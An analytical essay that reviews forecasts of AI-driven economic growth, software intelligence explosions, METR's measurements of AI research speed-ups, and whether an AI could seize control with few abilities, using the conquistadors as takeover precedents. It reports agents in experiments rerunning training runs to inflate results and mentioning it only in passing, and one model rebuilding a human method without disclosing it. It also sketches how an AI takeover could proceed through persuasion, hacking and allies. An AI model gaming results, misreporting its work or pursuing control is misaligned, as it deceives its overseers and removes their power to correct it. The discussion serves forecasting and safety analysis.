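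In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The estimate assumes that AI can do all human work but invents nothing new, and that factories keep using 2017 methods. Output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Doing without fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years. The incentive to start would be strong. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

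These rates apply to an economy that already has the robots. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, with factories making tens of millions of robots a year within a few years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from real factories and estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030, with precision gears as the tightest constraint. That is slower than Binder's figure suggests, though they leave out any help from the robots themselves. If the world made 10 million robots in one year and doubled production every year after that, it would have made three billion in total, roughly one for each worker alive today, during the ninth year.

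A small automated sector can soon overtake the rest of the economy. Suppose it starts with 1 of 100 units of output and doubles every year, while the other 99 units stay the same. It catches up after *t* years, when 2^*t* = 99, which gives about 6.6 years.

| Years since the start (invented figures) | Automated sector | Everything else | Automated share | Growth in total output over the next year |
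|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 99 | 24% | 24% |
| 6.6 | 99 | 99 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 91% | 91% |

The human sector in this example never shrinks, but its share of output falls from 99 per cent to 9 per cent in ten years. An error in the automated sector's starting share matters less than an error in its growth rate. If the sector began at 0.1 per cent, it would need only 3.3 more years to reach half of output, whereas doubling every two years would delay that until year 13.

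*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a full explosion of this kind would require an AI takeover, which it defines broadly as AIs making the decisions without human interference, whether they seized that power or people gave it to them. In the paper's model, production needs both hardware, which acts, and software, which decides what to do, and more of one is little use without more of the other. If human managers, politicians and officers still made the important decisions, their speed would limit everything else.

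Binder's figures suggest that people could keep making the decisions for quite a while. As in the earlier weak-links example, output could grow twentyfold while humans still did one task in 20. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People might therefore meet most of their material needs without handing over the decisions, if they shared the proceeds. The pressure to hand them over would come from rivalry, since any company or country that removed its human decision-makers could outgrow those that kept them.

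### Why people might not get control back

People often delegate decisions, for instance to pilots or pension funds, and keep the ability to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

Lost skills would make recovery harder. If nobody had run a power station without AI for thirty years, few people would know how. People can relearn skills if they have time and enough to eat, but switching off the machines might deprive them of both. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which no country can turn off without enormous harm.

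In the example above, shutting down the automated sector in year ten would remove 91 per cent of output, but people would be no poorer than when they started, because the other 99 units would remain. The danger would be much greater if they had let the old farms and factories close, and some proposals to keep automation reversible are meant to prevent such closures.

Reversal might still be possible, though terribly damaging, as long as people could insist on it. Their last resort has always been revolt, and Kulveit and colleagues think a state with automated surveillance and weapons could stop a revolt before it began. A country also could not safely disarm alone. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

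Growiec and Prettner treat the handover as irreversible for the more general reason that AI's abilities grow so much faster than human ones that people could never catch up. This is an assumption of their model rather than a result. It is reasonable if the AIs resist, but obedient AIs could be far more capable than people and still hand control back when told to.

### Owning and taxing the machines

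People who don't work can still have influence if they own the machines. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek examine, machines can do any job, and output is *AK* + *BL*, the machines' contribution plus the workers'. As the number of machines grows, the workers' share of output, *BL*/(*AK* + *BL*), falls towards zero, but their wages needn't fall. Wages could rise quickly if machines remained imperfect substitutes for people, because plentiful machines would make the remaining human skills more valuable. People might still pay for services such as human childcare, sport and religious services. Wages could also fall, for example if investors moved equipment away from human workers to build robots. In each case most income would go to owners, so a population with shares in the machines could be far richer than people are today.

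Owners who spent their income would still lose ground to anyone who reinvested more. Binder estimates that an economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output, compared with every year if it reinvested everything. Suppose people owned 99 per cent of the machines and lived off half the output, while an ambitious government, or a company whose AIs cared only about growth, owned 1 per cent and reinvested everything. The smaller holding would overtake the larger in about 17 years. By then the people's own machines would have multiplied about a thousandfold, so people would have become very rich while losing influence.

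People who owned nothing would depend on tax-funded support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI may gradually erode governments' two main tax bases, wages and human consumption. They find that taxes on consumption could raise most of the revenue when AI first displaces workers. Later, if autonomous AIs produced most of the value and absorbed a growing share of resources, governments might have to tax the AIs themselves. They treat this as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

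A tax like this could also stop the fastest investors from outgrowing everyone else. It would work only if a government could make them pay and wanted to share the money, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would stay generous to people it no longer needed. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, stayed one, and put much of the oil money into a public fund. That precedent is encouraging, but Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

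### Law, and agents cleverer than their employers

Many people already live securely without economic or military power. Pensioners own homes and savings, and younger, stronger people don't take these from them. The same courts protect everyone's property, so seizing a pensioner's house would make everyone else's less secure. AI-run companies that traded with one another would also need contracts and courts, so they might keep the rules that protect human property even after humans had become a small part of the economy.

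The history of the English landed aristocracy supports part of this reply. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning capital did not preserve their influence, but many stayed rich for generations. Their decline therefore looks like relative disempowerment and suggests that property law can prevent absolute disempowerment. The comparison is less reassuring about full automation, because the entrepreneurs still depended on human workers, police and judges, who had their own rights to defend.

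Legislators could also change the rules. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons in 2030, take over nearly all work, and soon outnumber humans as consumers and voters. The only people who still matter economically are the few who own robots in places where that is still legal. Legislators could prevent that outcome by refusing machines the vote, as long as people still chose the legislators.

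Hanson's argument about a young king and his ministers also applies to people who keep their property but rely on AIs to manage it. On Overcoming Bias, he suggests that losses to agents usually grow in proportion to the business they handle. If managers cost owners a tenth of their gains, an owner with gains of 100 keeps 90, and one with a cleverer manager and gains of 1,000 keeps 900. The owner would end up worse off only if these losses grew much faster than the business, and Hanson knows of no research on agents that predicts this. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists a similar counterargument, that people already own software that far outperforms them at many tasks and have not been disempowered.

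The same page quotes Cotra's less reassuring version of Hanson's young king. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. He has no adult ally, and every candidate knows how to seem trustworthy in an interview. Cleverer candidates would make better managers, but the dishonest ones would be harder to spot. Hanson's king is safer if his ministers have reason to expose each other, so the comparison depends partly on whether AIs would report one another's misconduct.

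Much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* would hold even if managers were honest. An owner whose estate is managed perfectly still loses influence if the rest of the economy grows much faster than the estate does.

Aligned AIs could do more than manage honestly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for individual people's interests and keep pace with automated companies. Such a delegate could explain an unreadable law or spot a manipulative advertisement, and it would be the ally that Cotra's child lacked. But it could not restore the bargaining power that people once had as workers and soldiers, and without that power, a government could ignore even the delegate's best arguments.

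In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise think that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems but not all. Agreements to share power may be possible only before an intelligence explosion, since the winners would have little reason to sign them afterwards.

### Which parts need misaligned AI

Ordinary people could lose most of their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. What Hendrycks and colleagues call erosion of control could also happen with such AIs. Christiano's "whimper" is a borderline case, because an AI that raises profits as instructed is obeying its developers, even if they hoped that profit would bring something better. His "bang" requires AIs that seek influence for themselves.

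Growiec and Prettner seem to disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about how much alignment would help. They write the probability of "doom", meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄,

where *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over the decisions, *p*₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and *p*₄ the chance that an initially aligned AI can't correct its goals when circumstances change. If the first two were certain and the last two were 10 per cent each (invented figures), doom would have a 19 per cent chance. If *p*₃ and *p*₄ were zero, doom would be impossible however much people had handed over. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, hold that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

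Most of this difference comes from different meanings of "aligned". Growiec and Prettner mean aligned with the long-run flourishing of humankind, and they expect a single AI to end up making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues consider many AIs, each serving its own company or government. They would count an AI that faithfully maximised one company's profits at everyone else's expense as aligned, while Growiec and Prettner would count it as misaligned.

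Misalignment matters more to whether the loss of influence is permanent. If the AIs were obedient, their owners could tell them to reopen the old farms, retrain people and hand back decisions gradually, without cutting off anyone's food. The obstacles would be human, such as owners who refused or countries that feared falling behind, and the people who gave the orders could remove them by agreement. If the AIs were misaligned and controlled the weapons and power supply, they could ignore even a unanimous order to stop.

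## Whether AI research will run ahead of the rest of the economy

Whether loss of control or economic surpassing comes first depends heavily on whether AI speeds up its own development long before it changes most jobs. If it does, a few companies could build systems beyond human control while economic growth still looks ordinary, as Kokotajlo and Christiano fear. If AI research is limited by the same need for chips, data and experience as everything else, research and the wider economy will speed up at about the same pace, and the public will have years of evidence to react to.

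### Why research might go first

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects superintelligence by 2030 anyway, because he thinks AI can easily check how well it is doing at AI research.

Developers build a language model by first training it to predict text. They then test it on text it has never seen, and any method that raises the score is an improvement. AI can therefore get better at this research much as it gets better at mathematics, by trying things and keeping what works. Patel suggests other measures, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Better research would produce AI that is better at other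 jobs. He imagines as much progress in a single year as from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to GPT-6.

One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is choosing the measure, because researchers have to turn a vague goal into a score that an AI can't cheat on, and they need data to do it. Patel answered with a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. They didn't need expertise in other fields, so an AI that could do their job could presumably improve data too. This is a good answer for the prediction stage, where a reliable score has existed for years, but a weaker one for teaching an AI to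 run a project or give sound advice, where researchers still have to turn a vague goal into a reliable score.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and laboratories have worked hardest. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. AI research should therefore run ahead of other work to the extent that it resembles programming.

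### The feedback loop

Christiano fears a feedback loop in which each gain in software efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. But each gain may also be harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty and slows down if it doesn't.

Forecasters use *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If *S* is software efficiency and *C* is all the research done so far, *S* grows in proportion to *C*^*r*. Each doubling of *S* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But each doubling also doubles the AI research workforce, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. If *r* is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last on the same chips, producing a software intelligence explosion.

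The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes two months, which is an invented figure.

| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings completed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 4 |
| 1 | The same | 6 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 times as long | 9 |
| 3.6 | 0.6 times as long | No limit after about five months |

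A year could still be dangerous with a value below one. At 0.8, software becomes 16 times as efficient because the first doubling is so quick. At 1.2, it becomes 512 times as efficient. The formula breaks down in the bottom row, since there must be some limit to what a chip can do.

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If effort had doubled while efficiency tripled, *r* would be about 1.6. In 2024 Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then all at Epoch AI, estimated *r* at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented, and above one for computer vision. A year later Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress more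 than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

Their range covers every row of the table. If equal proportional steps within it are equally likely, the chance that *r* is above one is about 58 per cent. Laboratories bought more chips for experiments as they hired more people, so part of the apparent return on research effort in the historical data came from the extra chips, and *r* would be lower if the number of chips stayed fixed. On the other hand, most of the data record only how efficiently software does an old task, and counting new abilities would raise *r*.

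### The slowest tenth of the work

The formula applies only once AI does all the research. Until then, research has weak links of its own, the parts that AI can't do. If AI does a share *a* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, and people do the remainder at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

If AI does 90 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about nine. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, because even if it did its share instantly, the overall speedup could not exceed tenfold.

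| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5 times | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

People who expect an explosion reply that the human share of the work won't stay at a tenth. If AI took over nine-tenths of what remained, the speed-up would rise from ninefold to fiftyfold. Even a ninefold speed-up would fit nine years of progress into one, which might be enough for developers to lose track of what they were building while people still did a tenth of the work.

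The reply is less convincing if the last tenth consists of waiting for experiments to finish. A large training run takes weeks however clever the researchers are, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number at once. Better researchers could pick more informative experiments, try ideas on smaller models and catch mistakes before wasting a run. If they then needed only a tenth as many experiments, the overall speed-up would again be about fiftyfold. Nobody knows how large such savings could be, because human researchers have never had so much need for them.

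When METR studied Anthropic, it found no obvious bottleneck in algorithms, data, or chips for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. METR wasn't confident in this finding because its view had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of the report, so outsiders can't judge the part that matters most to this objection.

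### From tasks to measured speed-ups

Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds tried to model research and the economy together. Its unit was "effective compute", the processing power of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. His best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it helps improve chips and software, and companies spend more on both. His median estimate for getting from 20 per cent to 100 per cent was about three years. To grow 10,000-fold in that time, effective compute would have to double about every 2.7 months.

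It is hard to say when that three-year period starts, because nobody can observe the moment when AI becomes able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks. Newer forecasts mostly start from progress inside the AI companies. Davidson's later work with Houlden examines how far software improvements alone could take AI once it has fully automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, forecasts milestones including AI that can do all AI research and, later, AI that outdoes the best human experts at every task done on a computer. After METR's report, it thought the first of these two was more likely than not to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

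The other big change since 2023 is that AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, or to let outsiders measure it. Forecasters no longer have to base all their guesses on economic models, although some of the best evidence is secret.

### What METR has measured

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has an estimated 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to show how success falls as the tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

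In March 2025, the best models could handle tasks that take a person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could handle new, harder tasks with checkable answers that take a person up to 27 hours, and that the length of task models could handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year, and by November 2027 the best models would handle tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks.

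That is much faster than the long-run trend, but progress may not have sped up recently. In January, METR (2026) estimated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The November figure is about 110 days. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but these tests of public models don't clearly show progress speeding up over the past year.

The exact lengths of the time horizons are also less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, including cases where people tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the variation between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

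METR also warns against reading the horizon as a measure of jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are about as familiar with them as a new employee would be, whereas an experienced worker might finish much sooner. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some newer tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is part of AI research, so the first result suggests that even in this field AI does not yet do every part of the job.

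The strongest claim that AI research is pulling ahead comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw unreleased models, internal surveys and training data, and interviewed about 15 staff. Scores on Anthropic's own index of model abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz points out that the change is clear only when the unreleased models are included. This may be why tests of public models don't show it.

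The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently, according to Rodriguez. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds progress is only 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, and that the scores are just the part Anthropic let it publish. This may well be true, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

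Helping researchers is also very different from replacing them. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. By the formula above, doing a quarter of the work instantly would speed up research by only a third. Most of the doubling must therefore come from AI making people faster, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR. The feedback loop needs progress in replacing researchers, because a company can't double its human researchers by making its software more efficient.

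### Tests of whole research projects

Two experiments in 2026 gave AI agents a research problem and left them to it. Both went badly for the agents.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

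On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent in Owen's full report, which is no useful improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that luck would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. AI research saves much less time when people have to check it line by line.

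Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still didn't match the human method. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding that method without disclosing it. This suggests that having the idea is only part of the difficulty, since models also struggled to implement an idea that was probably in their training data.

The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test closer to ordinary academic work. A Princeton-based team that included Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days to answer them. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, with web access and $3,000 each to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed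 the agents' papers as they would for a conference, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents could read the literature, set up computers and run hundreds of experiments. They proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor data. Within a day they had abandoned their most ambitious aims, and neither changed its approach much after that. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of doing better experiments. Each spent less than half its budget, and one stopped seven hours early.

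Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might also do better. But the failures are hard to explain as a matter of taste, because the agents' own reviewing tools found many of the same faults. The agents lacked judgement about which questions deserved more time, and exercising that judgement could easily be the slow tenth of the work.

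These results are consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic, since AI could double a laboratory's pace by writing code and running experiments while people decided what to try. But the results count against the idea that companies were already close to running the research loop without people when the tests took place. Owen and Bye say that AI is far from automating AI research, and that the newest models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

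### Revenue and ordinary work

Rapid improvement in AI might be expected to show up in sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. That is roughly a tripling each year, or a doubling every seven and a half months. Few large companies have ever grown so fast, but METR's time horizons double about twice as fast, and by November 2026 revenue growth at AI companies was slowing.

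The two rates measure different things. A model that can do a two-day task isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one that can do a one-day task, and companies often cut their prices as models improve. Still, we would expect a gap like this if research were running ahead of the economy, but also if test scores made AI look more useful than it is.

Measurements of real work help separate these explanations. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch would apply to a person. When an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his own tasks in February, AI failed every one. The later tests covered more kinds of work, so the comparison isn't exact, but AI is evidently getting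 better at ordinary office jobs as well as at benchmarks.

Naam is more sceptical. He uses company data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time in real research work, and gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so AI doing real work would reach today's extrapolated length in 18 months if it improved as fast as METR's horizons. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly and that the gap is growing.

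OpenAI's own figures show slower but substantial progress. Between March and October, its agents' success rate on research tasks that take people four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team. That is a very large share, but AI would have reached parity in Cotra's sense only if the researchers would rather lose all their human colleagues than the agents.

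Cost may also keep AI research ahead of the rest of the economy for a while. By October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and it gains a lot from building the next one sooner. A law firm or a builder's merchant could not spend nearly that much per employee. The same models can therefore change AI research years before most businesses can justify using them as intensively.

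Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI research. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. If spending explains most of the acceleration, progress could slow when investors lose patience, whereas a feedback loop in software would not need more money to continue.

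### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In their November debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel, the host, gives Kokotajlo's estimate as above 50 per cent and Erdil's as around 20 per cent, though Erdil himself said 10 to 20 per cent.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He also thinks progress will more likely than not speed up a lot after that. The chance of both exceeds 50 per cent only if each is fairly probable. For example, an 80 per cent chance of automation in time and a 65 per cent chance of a large acceleration give 52 per cent. He expects today's remaining weaknesses, such as the enormous amount of data AI needs to learn anything, to disappear quickly once research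 accelerates.

On the second part, Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make it likely that AI could improve itself by many factors of ten on a fixed stock of chips before the gains ran out. The wide range for *r* reflects the same uncertainty, and his caution about it seems reasonable.

His reasoning implies that the most persuasive evidence would be a group of AIs doing research without humans and finding improvements faster and faster without more chips. Another measurement of how much AI helps human researchers would be less relevant, because it would be little guide to what happens without them. Suppose Erdil's estimate is 15 per cent and Kokotajlo's is 55. To move Erdil to Kokotajlo's estimate, a result would have to be about seven times as likely if an explosion were coming as if it weren't. METR's report was not that decisive for Erdil, although it changed the mind of Greenblatt,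 who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026.

If 2027 passed without automated research, that would go against Kokotajlo's expectations, but it need not change his view of the following years much. If he gave automation a 55 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 25 per cent chance of arriving in the two years after that (the second figure is invented), he would give those two years a 56 per cent chance once 2027 had passed without it. It would be much stronger evidence against him if a company automated its research and progress hardly sped up, since that would test the part of his argument that Erdil disputes.

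Erdil forecasts substantial progress, with robots doing simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. If he is right about this and about the weak feedback loop, people will still be directing AI research while AI is learning to do housework.

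## Whether seizing control takes less than running an economy

Humans could lose control of AI before it outperforms them economically even if AI research never races ahead of other work. This would happen if gaining control took far fewer abilities than replacing people throughout the economy. An AI might then overpower humanity while still worse than people at plumbing, nursing and editing videos.

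### A few abilities or thousands

AI would need thousands of skills to outproduce humans everywhere, because each of Binder's 402 industries contains many different jobs. It would also need robots to use those skills, and deploying both would take years. AI might need only a few abilities to gain control: strategy, persuasion, hacking, and influence over the people who command soldiers and police.

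If running an economy also requires the abilities needed to seize control, such as strategy, persuasion and computer intrusion, AI will acquire them no later than it acquires all the abilities an economy needs. But seizing control requires a much higher level of each. A competent negotiator can run a purchasing department, while an AI seizing power would have to outwit generals, intelligence agencies and perhaps other AIs, all trying to stop it. Suppose, using invented dates, that AI is good enough at strategy, persuasion and computer intrusion for a takeover by 2031, is good enough for every job in 2035, and is installed throughout the economy by 2040. If it can't win over the people who command armed force until 2042, it will outperform humans economically two years before it can take control.

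A takeover also leaves less room for error. An AI that gets 80 per cent of an office's tasks right is useful, because someone can redo the rest. If a takeover needed five steps to succeed, each with an 80 per cent chance, the whole plan would have a 33 per cent chance of working. Three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 70 per cent, but the first failure would probably alert people.

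Taking control is at least easier than causing human extinction. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his RAND team thought extinction possible but immensely hard to bring about. An AI trying to take control could ignore scattered survivors and concentrate on the governments, companies and armies able to stop it.

### Small forces that took large empires

The main historical argument that a small force can gain control comes from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s. Kokotajlo described three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) to argue against the view that an AI starting out in a laboratory would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, and would therefore need godlike technology.

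| Leader | Own force | What he gained | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men, later 1,000 | The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 | 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors; smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men | The Inca emperor as a hostage, then the capital | Some Inca generals; a civil war and a plague |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies; reinforcements from Portugal |

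Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests that the Europeans also had practice at conquest, which made them better at finding allies and judging which promises they could safely break. They succeeded despite knowing little about the places they invaded and despite fighting one another. Cortés, for example, had to interrupt his campaign to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

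In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a "diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey. The conqueror can defeat opponents a few at a time, because each victory brings in allies for the next fight. A force of 500 that grew by half after every victory would pass 100,000 after the fourteenth. If it instead shrank by a tenth each time, about 114 would remain. A modest advantage can therefore decide the outcome if it lets the force gain more fighters than it loses with each victory.

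For AI, this suggests a scenario in which two groups of people struggle against each other, the group with AI advisers wins, and the advisers end up giving the orders.

### Allies, disease and bodies

Historians such as Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, reject the story that tiny, outnumbered Spanish forces quickly brought down great empires. In his account, as Publishers Weekly's review summarizes it, native allies so outnumbered the conquistadors that the conquest was in many ways a civil war. Kokotajlo's own figures support this account. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan, and that army may have been as large as the one defending the city.

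In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo says he thinks the conquest would have been impossible without these allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had held out against the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country, and they had their own aims. They were used to empires that taxed defeated cities and left them to govern themselves, but Spain meant to rule directly. Afterwards they negotiated some autonomy for the rest of the century, but within an exploitative colonial system.

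This weakens the claim that a tiny force can defeat a vast one. It does less damage to Kokotajlo's account of how takeovers happen, since he also credits the allies. But it suggests that an AI would need a population already so divided that large groups would rather accept its help than let their rivals win, and those groups would have to misjudge what they would lose by the alliance. The rivalry between the United States and China might provide that division. It is harder to say whether people would misjudge the alliance, since many have already read warnings about this.

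Other critics attribute the conquests mostly to smallpox. Kokotajlo at first partly agreed and limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who succeeded without a plague. But Albuquerque wanted ports, not whole empires, and he had the most help from home. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage before the epidemic spread, but he then had to fight his way out of the city with heavy losses. So none of the three cases shows a small force conquering and keeping an entire empire without the help of disease.

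Studying only the conquistadors who succeeded could also mislead. Asked at the talk about those who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly did.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a common objection to AI takeover, that computers have no arms or legs. A frequent reply is that an AI could pay people to act for it. The conquests support that reply, because nearly all the soldiers who attacked Tenochtitlan were allies of the Spaniards. But the Spaniards could physically seize an emperor, and they could eat local food after Cortés destroyed his ships. An AI would need electricity, which its opponents may control until it is self-sufficient.

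### Taking control and keeping it

Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532, but the Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But he failed to retake the capital, his followers lost heart, and he retreated.

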